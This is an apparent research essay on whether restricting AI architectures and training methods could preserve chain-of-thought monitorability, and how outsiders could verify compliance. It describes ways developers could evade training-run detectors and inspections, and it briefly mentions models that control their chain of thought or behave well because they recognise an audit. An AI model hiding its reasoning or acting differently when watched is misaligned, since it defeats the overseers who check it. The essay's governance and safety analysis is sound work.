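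Letting a finished model think for longer seems to add much less than training it to reason well. o3-pro, a version of o3 that spends more computing power on each answer, scores two points above o3 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 Pro scores 0.3 points above GPT-5. The index may understate these gains if both models in each pair already score near the maximum on many of its benchmarks. Longer reasoning also costs more. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price of AI output of a given quality roughly halved each year in 2025 and 2026, but that the cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens.

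Tools help most where a model makes mistakes that a program would not. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its small o4-mini model scored 92.7% on a school mathematics competition unaided and 99.5% when it could run Python code. Scaffolding is the software around a model that breaks up tasks, stores notes and sends failed work back for another attempt. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed tools, scaffolding and similar additions before reasoning models existed. They estimated that most of these additions raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. Companies have since built many of these methods into training, so the 2023 estimates should not be added to today's gains.

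Teams of agents can do more than a single agent. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that, on an internal test of research tasks, a lead agent directing several helpers did 90.2% better than one agent working alone, though such a team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Teams have since grown much larger. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is about a century of work for one agent, but it is unclear from this result how far a team of 100 would have got.

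### How long the gains can last

Reinforcement learning grew quickly partly because it started small. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses one. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases total compute by about 9%. Raising it to 100 nearly doubles the total, and raising it to 1,000 multiplies the total by another 5.5. Once a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it can no longer scale up reinforcement learning without a large increase in total compute.

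A December comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the LessWrong user of that name began in 2024, argues that each leading company got one such boost. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later, it could explain much of the acceleration that METR's staff credit mainly to AI labour. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI labour has sped up research, but that some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier. The difference matters for forecasts because a company can introduce large-scale reinforcement learning only once, whereas AI labour could keep growing.

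Gains after pretraining may also run out unless pretraining improves. That would fit Pachocki's view that pretraining matters most, whereas Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough. Results from recent models partly support both views. Anthropic's loss fell by only 0.002 from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 0.011 from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the capability score rose by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.8 points.

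机器之心 notes that the capability index has not matched the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the drop in loss, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A design restriction would allow the extra scale and any of the accumulated research that didn't change the design.

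### A lower cost and weaker protection

A restriction on architecture alone would leave all these routes open, so it would hold developers back much less than a general slowdown. Restricting training methods too would hold them back more, and the early reasoning models show roughly how much. In 2024, reviewers would have had to vet large-scale reinforcement learning before OpenAI could use it for o1, which scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI could then have gained another 6.5 points with o3 by extending the approved method, as long as the safety tools still worked. New training methods may soon bring larger gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

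The routes to improvement that vetting leaves open also weaken its protection. Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the result, and this includes some of the most dangerous skills. Software can check whether an attack broke into a computer system, or whether a change to training code sped up the run. A model could therefore become much better at hacking or AI research without leaving a vetted design. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes a similar objection to laws that judge models by the scale of their pretraining, since companies were already getting new capabilities from reasoning at the time of use.

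Safety tests also become outdated as models improve, even within one design, and models improve quickly. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 thirteen months later. Developers can also add tools or teams of agents after the tests. An approval would need to state the range of capability it covers, including the tools and number of agents allowed in testing, and lapse beyond that range. This would add a rule about outcomes to the restriction on designs.

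A supporter who mainly wants to preserve the safety tools could accept both consequences, because they have no reason to object to progress that leaves those tools working. However well it worked, the restriction would offer little to someone who thinks models are already becoming too capable for any available safeguard.

### Would a restriction push developers towards reinforcement learning?

If pretraining were limited, Kaplan expects developers to pretrain small models with little compute, then train them very heavily with reinforcement learning. They might also move some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it would not count towards the limit. Such heavy reinforcement learning would magnify the effects of any flaw in how an environment scores a model.

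Kaplan published results from automated alignment audits of four recent Claude models as evidence that better pretraining is safer. A lower score means less misbehaviour, and the score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest pretraining. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit.

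A design restriction should push developers toward improvements outside pretraining less strongly than a loss limit does. Once a developer reaches a loss limit, it can improve its models only by means other than pretraining. Under a design restriction, it can still pretrain bigger models of the vetted architecture on more and better data. It probably gives up little improvement each year by forgoing new architectures, and it can make that up in pretraining or elsewhere. The push would become strong if the rule barred an architecture that was as big an advance as the transformer was in 2017.

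Automated researchers could strengthen the push towards building more training environments. People who specialise in architecture may take months to become useful elsewhere, but a developer can reassign thousands of agents in an afternoon. Environments suit agents because each is a small, self-contained piece of software. Agents will also produce flawed environments quickly, though, and adding good ones may not offset the flawed ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same compute favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

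Steering developers towards pretraining is not clearly safer, since better pretraining also makes models harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its chain of thought better than earlier models did, but argues that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring. Whether monitors improve as much as the models they watch has to be tested, and the UK AI Security Institute's recent results on monitors that see only actions are discouraging.

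A restriction could cover environments without requiring approval for each one. Reviewers could approve rules for what a checker may reward and then inspect a random sample. If 1% of a developer's environments were flawed, a sample of 300 would include at least one flawed environment about 95% of the time. But if the developer had 5,000 environments, 50 would be flawed, and the sample would contain only about three of them. The developer would still have to find the other 47 or so before training.

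## Can outsiders check which design a training run used?

A design restriction works only if outsiders can tell what a company trained. They would need to know whether a large training run happened, what architecture the model had, and which training method the company used. Chips and electricity use can reveal a large run but little about the design. Saved weights and training code can establish the architecture. Evidence about the training method is the hardest to collect, because it is scattered across reward code, data, logs and the memories of staff.

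A developer could misdescribe a run or hide it altogether. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat these as separate problems and describe six layers of evidence that could help with both: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think it will probably be possible to evade the layers that rely on chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

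### Finding the run

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty he co-wrote, Scher (2025) says that one H100 chip uses about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. He also estimates that about three factories make the main component of nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave. He is less sure about small sites. The draft treaty set its threshold at eight H100s, which cost $200,000 to $300,000.

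Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to work out what the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces while it ran 17 language models and 25 unrelated programs. Their classifier distinguished training from ordinary use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen. Training is easy to recognise largely because of the optimiser update, when the chip changes the model's weights in each step. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% when the operator mixed a light form of fine-tuning with other work, but a second test, for individual updates, raised it to at least 98%.

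In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work (answering users or sitting idle) and had it flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The experiment used one chip and a small model, and no operator adapted to the detector.

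An operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work used to set a detector's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still flagged training that ran openly, so inspectors who tested it with a known example would have thought it worked.

These methods suit a rule that forbids all training on certain chips. A design restriction allows training, so the recordings of permitted work would have to include it, and Kimpson found that a detector trained on such recordings also accepts hidden training. Power readings could still confirm an owner's declaration that a data centre is only serving users, but this is harder when the readings cover a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that five kinds of non-training work, including a simple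 repeating calculation, looked like training in at least 97% of traces.

Limiting communication between chips avoids some of this difficulty. Chips in a large training run have to exchange updates constantly, while groups of chips that serve users need to exchange very little data. Scher describes capping the traffic between groups of chips so that they could serve users but not take part in a large run efficiently. Better methods for training across distant sites would weaken such a cap.

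### Checking the architecture

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to identify the model a chip helped train. At random moments, software built into the chip would copy the part of the model's weights in its memory and store a hash of that copy, a short code that changes if the data changes at all. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes, and ask the developer for the weights and the full record of the run that produced them.

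Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of those 10,000 will have saved at least one after a month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 9.5% chance of holding evidence, and inspecting 24 chips gives a 91% chance of finding some. If the run used only 100 chips, inspectors would need to check about 2,400 for a similar chance.

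Shavit estimated that catching training runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips and shrinks as the run gets larger.

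The copied weights prove little without the record of the run, which Shavit calls a training transcript. It contains the data in order, the settings, the random starting point and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved during training. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so Shavit borrows a method called proof of learning. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats only the training between them, and checks that the result is close to the later checkpoint.

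If a developer faked 5% of the training segments between checkpoints, and every fake failed when re-run, then re-running 59 randomly chosen segments would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. In a run of 10,000 segments, this check would use 0.6% of the original computing power. If the developer had faked only ten of those segments, the same check would catch at least one about 6% of the time.

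To re-run a segment, the inspector needs the real training code, which would reveal the architecture. The weights alone are not enough. Nanbeige's 22 layers, for example, are stored the same way whether the model runs them once or twice. But if a developer trained with two passes per token and the inspector re-ran a segment with one, the resulting weights would differ, so the test should expose a false claim about looping.

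The test has to tolerate small differences because even an honest re-run does not match the original exactly. *OVIG* (2026), a recent version of the method in which a committee repeats segments of training, attributes them to differences in hardware, software and the order in which numbers are added. A cheater could try to stay within that tolerance. Researchers have also shown ways to fool the original proof of learning, and in 2023 Shavit knew of no version with a proof of security. A developer under a design restriction would be harder to catch than the cheaters proof of learning was designed to catch, because it knows the run's true history and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost to invent a false one.

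Shavit suggests making the developer commit to its settings and data before training by storing a hash of them on the chips. The developer could not then invent a training history to fit the copied weights, because it would not yet know what those weights will be. Inspectors could also require a random starting point that they can check, which would stop a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a test that relies on models briefly overfitting to data they have just seen. If a model does unusually well on a batch of data right after the developer claims to have trained on it, the claim is more likely to be true.

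A cryptographic proof would be stronger because it could show mathematically that the stated computation produced the weights, without revealing the computation or the weights. In 2023 Shavit judged that such methods slowed the computation too much for the largest models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to verify training in hardware, using an extra processor sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure alongside the AI chip. In principle, the processor could record which training techniques a developer used and prove that certain operations did not take place. The paper also covers proposals in which a large run can start only after all required parties have signed it cryptographically. Under a design restriction, a reviewer could refuse to sign code for a design that had not been vetted.

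Developers would be reluctant to hand inspectors their code, data and weights, so Shavit proposes using a small group of chips that both sides trust and that are cut off from all networks. The developer first gives the inspectors only hashes of its files. Later it loads the files onto the trusted chips, which check them against the hashes, re-run the chosen segments and report whether they passed. The calculator for opaque serial depth could also run there and report only whether the model is under the ceiling. Shavit warns that trusted chips compatible with a developer's own may be hard to maintain, and Baker and colleagues list building them among the tasks still to do. The developer would also have to store every checkpoint, each of which may take up terabytes, until the inspectors had finished.

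### Checking the training method

Reinforcement learning makes transcripts much less useful. A developer can commit to its pretraining data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data itself as it attempts tasks. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the commitment to this data. That was a small gap in 2023, but companies now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning. A developer could still commit to its reward code and environments, which would show whether a reward depended on the chain of thought but not how often the developer had changed the training in response to a monitor.

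Someone inside the company would have to watch for that. METR staff have worked inside Anthropic since August 2026, at first studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. Bot Mutiny estimates their effort at about two and a half full-time staff and reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October. Сизов's Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) says the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

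Such evaluators may be able to see an architecture but may not be allowed to describe it publicly. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, which Сизов says include information about model architectures. METR may say that Anthropic removed something, and whether it considers the removal justified, without revealing the information. So if METR learned that a new Claude model looped its layers, Anthropic could stop it from saying so, but METR might still be able to say that the model broke a published rule on designs. In its study of Anthropic's research, METR could share its highest-level conclusions and listed which important evidence it could not discuss. A design restriction could require evaluators to publish a yes or no on compliance and let developers redact the rest.

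OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that these groups may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible, among other things, depending on what each evaluation needs. He welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

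Several of these projects are relevant to training methods. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. These projects are about misbehaviour, and none has the stated aim of confirming which architecture OpenAI used.

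The terms would limit what evaluators could report about a design. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned an undeclared change to the reward, Apollo might be able to say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which OpenAI decides on requests for further access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, where a new design would appear first. Its full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the research teams will see the findings that Transluce cannot publish.

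Embedded evaluators do have the advantage of starting before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who can read the code before a run starts could also object to the design before the developer pays for the run.

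Staff can reveal things that an evaluator never sees. The public first heard about Astra's possible loops through a leak, not through an inspection or disclosure rule. Baker and colleagues see whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple and well precedented, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. AI agents could reduce the number of people who know. If 50 people knew about a forbidden run and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it is about 64%. If agents did most of the work and only five people knew, the chance would be about 10%.

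### Cases that defeat the checks

Design restrictions apply only above some scale, so small secret experiments would not break them, but a developer could use such experiments to prepare a forbidden design. Eight H100s running at full speed for a year can do about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, somewhat less than GPT-3 took. Enforcing a treaty that also restricts research would require finding such experiments, and Scher calls checking compliance with a research ban one of the weak points of the draft treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce agreements, excludes consumer graphics cards.

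A developer could also change a vetted model after inspectors have approved the training. It might fine-tune the model on a few chips or raise the number of passes a looped model makes. Fine-tuning uses so little computing power that inspectors could not reliably detect it by sampling chips. Changing the number of passes needs no training, so inspectors would have to check the model in use. They could keep a hash of the approved weights and code, then recompute a random sample of the model's answers on trusted chips. If a model approved for two passes were running eight, its answers would usually differ from the recomputed ones. Baker and colleagues include this kind of check in their framework, but small random variations in how chips run a model complicate it.

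Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, is harder to detect. A company could secretly train a latent-reasoning model, have it write millions of worked solutions and train an ordinary transformer on them. The transformer would pass every check on its own architecture and training run. Its data would be in the transcript, but inspectors could not tell from the text which model wrote it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records everything entering or leaving a group of chips, which could show when the text arrived and perhaps where it came from. Inspectors would still need to find the secret model, or require developers to name the source of all model-written data and penalise false statements. Distillation would do less damage to monitoring than using the forbidden model directly, because the transformer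 would still have to write out its long reasoning.

Frontier models also need less computing power than many monitoring plans assume. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are for training runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Performing 10^26 operations in three months would take about 12,900 H100s at full speed, while 10^25 would take about 1,300 and 10^24 about 130. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about 15 months and 10^24 in about two and a half years. By then the run would be too small for these methods, even though the model would be just as capable.

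backslashN worried about Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 operations, and pointed to a proposal called Plan A. Under that plan, governments would let everyone see new algorithms because they would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that whether this is a problem depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that even with this year's gains in efficiency, a model as good as Fable 5 would take about 10^26 operations. If he is right, inspectors could still find an attempt to match the strongest models, but a rule meant to cover most new models would need a much lower threshold and many more inspections.

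### Who could check whom today

An evaluator invited in by a company could check an architecture now, without new hardware. The evaluator would read the code that launched the run, calculate the model's depth, re-run a few segments on the company's own chips, and confirm that the approved weights are the ones in use. The company would have to trust a handful of people with some of its most valuable secrets, but it would only need to publish the verdict. Because the evaluator would rely on the company's records, this check would not rule out a run that the company had hidden from its own staff or carried out elsewhere.

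A government could do more about hidden runs at home. It could question staff under oath, require companies to report where their chips are, and punish false declarations. Shavit notes that refusing an inspection could count as evidence of guilt, as it does in financial audits. But the government's officials would then hold the secrets of several competing companies, and a leak would hurt all of them.

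Rival governments could verify much less. They could find each other's large data centres and estimate the number of chips, but neither would readily let the other read its companies' training code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification research as nascent. Until both sides have trusted chips and tested sensors, the United States and China could check a limit on the size of training runs far better than a list of permitted designs. To check a list, they would need inspectors at each other's sites, as the draft treaty proposes, or intelligence and whistleblowers.

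## Would developers keep to a restriction?

Whether developers would keep to a design restriction depends on how much they would gain from a forbidden design, how long they could use it before being caught, and what they would lose then. They would be under considerable pressure to cheat. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

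### A repeated game

In July, Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, but all do worse if everyone cheats than if no one does. Suppose two developers each decide every six months whether to keep to vetted designs. The table shows one developer's payoff for each six-month period, in invented units.

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival breaks the rule |
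|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the rule | 3 | 0 |
| Developer breaks the rule | 4 | 1 |

The developer scores one point more by breaking the rule, whatever the rival does. But if both break it, neither has an advantage, both have models that are harder to monitor, and each scores 1 when it could have scored 3.

Because the game repeats, the rival can retaliate. Suppose each developer keeps the rule until it discovers that the other has broken it, and then trains whatever it likes. A cheat scores one extra point per period until the rival finds out, and two fewer points in every period after that. Let w be the weight a developer gives to the next six months compared with the current six, and n the number of periods before discovery. Keeping the rule pays if

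w^n ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3

The numerator is a developer's gain from cheating while its rival complies, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff from cheating alone and its payoff when both cheat.

A patient developer with a w of 0.9 would keep the rule even if discovery took two years, because 0.9^4 is about 0.66. A developer that sees an even chance of the race ending within six months has a w of about 0.5. It would keep the rule if discovery took six months but break it if discovery took a year, because 0.5^2 is only 0.25. So quick detection matters more as developers come to believe they are close to automating AI research.

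A better design makes cheating more attractive. If a developer scored 10 by cheating alone, w^n would have to be at least 7/9, or about 0.78, for the developer to keep to the restriction. The impatient developer would then cheat even if its rival found out within six months.

### What a cheat would gain

Effective compute gives a more concrete measure of the temptation to cheat. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by six each year, and new architectures supply a cautious 30% of that progress, a developer that breaks the restriction gains a factor of about 1.7 a year over a rival that follows it. If this advantage builds up steadily and inspectors discover it after six months, the violator has √1.7, or about 1.3, times the rival's effective compute. If algorithms supply 70% of all progress, total effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, so the violator's lead is about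 five weeks.

| Advantage per year | Found after 3 months | Found after 6 months | Found after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.05× (1 week) | 1.1× (2 weeks) | 1.2× (4 weeks) |
| 1.7× | 1.14× (3 weeks) | 1.3× (5 weeks) | 1.7× (11 weeks) |
| 10× | 1.8× (12 weeks) | 3.2× (23 weeks) | 10× (47 weeks) |

A penalty has to outweigh this gain even after it is discounted by the chance of escaping detection. If inspectors catch half of all violations, a five-week gain calls for a penalty that sets the developer back more than ten weeks, such as an order to delete the model and train again on a vetted design. If they catch one in ten, the setback has to be about a year. A gain as large as the transformer's at 2017 scale, a factor of 77, would put a cheat about 20 months ahead. Even with a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed three years, which would probably put the company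 out of business. A fine alone would also let the cheat keep whatever it had learned, including any training data the forbidden model had generated.

The real game may be milder, because a developer that cheats bears some of the harm. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would likely have caught the Hugging Face attack had it been running. A developer that relies on such monitoring to control its own agents loses something by making it useless. If that loss cut the payoff for cheating alone from 4 to 2.5, each developer would prefer to keep the rule as long as the other did, and would mainly need assurance about its rival. Anthropic has described a similar position on a pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause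 if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. But that promise doesn't bind Anthropic until somebody builds a way to verify what the other developers do.

Accidental breaches are a problem for any rule that depends on retaliation. If each of five developers had a 10% chance each year of breaking the rule by mistake, there would be a 41% chance of at least one breach in the first year. Anthropic's repeated accidental training on the chain of thought suggests such mistakes are likely. If every breach ended the agreement, it would not last long, so developers would need a way to report and fix accidental breaches before their rivals responded.

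### The monitorability tax

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, call the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable the "monitorability tax", and compare it with the benefit to society. The size of the tax determines which kind of arrangement could work. If it is small, companies could agree among themselves to accept it. If it is larger, some company will be tempted to break the agreement, so a government would have to impose the same requirement on every developer in its jurisdiction. If it is so large that companies might move research abroad, or that a country might fall behind by regulating, governments would need an international agreement.

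OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* uses the same phrase more narrowly, for the extra cost of running a smaller model that writes out more of its reasoning. A company can measure that cost on its existing models, but nobody can measure the institute's tax until someone builds an unmonitorable model that beats the best monitorable ones.

The institute's researchers asked a mixed group of technical safety people to guess how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI reaches human level. The median guess was about ten times, though answers varied hugely. One of the researchers tentatively suggested that coordination would probably fail if the efficiency penalty exceeded about threefold. By that standard, companies could probably forgo looping voluntarily, since SMELT puts its savings at 7% to 18%, but not latent reasoning if the tenfold guess is right.

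The disadvantage of keeping to a restriction also compounds. A developer that gives up a 1.3-fold gain each year falls behind by a factor of three in about four years, and one that gives up a 1.7-fold gain does so in about two. A voluntary agreement that developers keep to easily at first could therefore need legal enforcement a few years later.

### How voluntary limits have fared

Appeals for voluntary restraint across the whole industry have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed it and no company paused.

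The 2025 call to preserve readable reasoning had better-placed supporters. Korbak wrote it with 40 colleagues, including Pachocki of OpenAI, Hubinger of Anthropic and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI later asked researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability "as long as possible". Neither appeal set a limit that others could see a developer break.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading American developers, recommended norms that come closer to a design restriction. It said that, "all else equal", developers should prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning, until interpretability tools offer similar insight. For example, they might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The Forum added that other considerations may override these norms.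 A company could therefore follow them and still adopt a looped transformer if it made the model cheaper or better, because all else would not be equal.

OpenAI released Astra about seven months later. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that Pachocki said the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. OpenAI admitted in the system card that the chains of thought had become much harder to monitor. The company drew a good deal of criticism, and Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Altman to explain, but the model stayed on sale. *Transparency Disclosures* reasonably concludes that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

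Developers have been more willing to publish unfavorable findings about their models than to give up a design. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability "more challenging compared to past models", though it found the chain of thought still legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. An audit in *Transparency Disclosures* found that none of the three companies it covered publishes all five of the indicators it recommends, although at least one company publishes each indicator. No developer has confirmed using latent reasoning in a frontier model.

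Promises about architecture are weaker. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about a model's architecture where that is highly relevant to risk, but warns of leaks. Redwood Research wants externally verified reports on architecture, which would give rivals the assurance they need without requiring anyone to give up a design first.

Support for slowing down has been much broader than support for any particular limit. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July letter. On 12 September the four largest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By the end of the month six companies had signed an accord at the White House, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal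 controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers how companies supervise their work but does not restrict their choice of designs.

So far, the less a limit burdens companies, the more readily they have tended to accept it. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, and Häggström objects that the company won't adopt the longer one it wants in law without a guarantee that OpenAI and others will do the same, which is the reluctance the game predicts.

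A company would lose less ground by adopting a design restriction alone than by pausing alone. Anthropic argued in June, according to Dawn, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else. But a company that kept to vetted designs could continue training bigger models with better data, and it would still be able to monitor its own agents. If new architectures supply 10% to 15% of algorithmic progress, it would lose about a month of progress a year. A company could therefore adopt the restriction before its competitors without falling far behind, at least for a year or two.

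### Incentives inside a company

Teams within a company may judge a restriction differently. A research team that finds a more efficient design sees the benefit at once in its benchmark scores, while a monitoring team may not discover the harm until months later, when the design is already part of the next model. Giving the monitoring team a veto before training would help, but the people who set the release schedule could still overrule the team.

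Money also affects what leaders say about restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A limit on everyone would have suited Anthropic whether or not its concern was genuine, and Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its waiting period and pretraining delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to losing a much better design.

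Employees, though, can push developers to keep to a restriction. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. If researchers preferred to work where they could read a model's reasoning, a developer that gave up readable reasoning would find it harder to recruit them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks such feedback usually has good effects but worries that candidates may cite a practice merely to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which encourages others to race too.

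The July letter, which asked the US government for tools to slow AI research, gives some idea of how many staff care about the issue. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) counts 533 first-day signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They did not promise to refuse work on any design, so the letter is better evidence that staff would support a rule than that they would enforce one.

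### Agreements between rivals and the law

American companies could break the law by agreeing on a design restriction. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms (the "rule of reason"), but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could be condemned automatically, and that the features that would make it work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for defection, would also help prove that an unlawful agreement existed.

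Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But companies that relied on this defence would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

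*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a case that four subscribers to AI services filed on 18 September, six days after the companies' leaders endorsed a slowdown. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

A design restriction looks less like a limit on output than a pause does, because every company could still train and sell as many models as it liked. But if the forbidden design were much cheaper, customers could complain that competing companies had agreed to withhold it.

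Companies could reduce the risk by acting separately, each publishing its own policy on designs and hiring an evaluator to report publicly whether it had kept to that policy. Felstead considers a similar arrangement for pauses, in which each company makes its own contract with a shared auditor. He finds it easier to defend than a pact, but still risky because one company's failed test would halt another's work. Under separate design policies, a failure would affect only the company that failed. If the evaluator reported that a company had broken its policy, a rival could then drop its own, so the retaliation in the game could work without an agreement between them.

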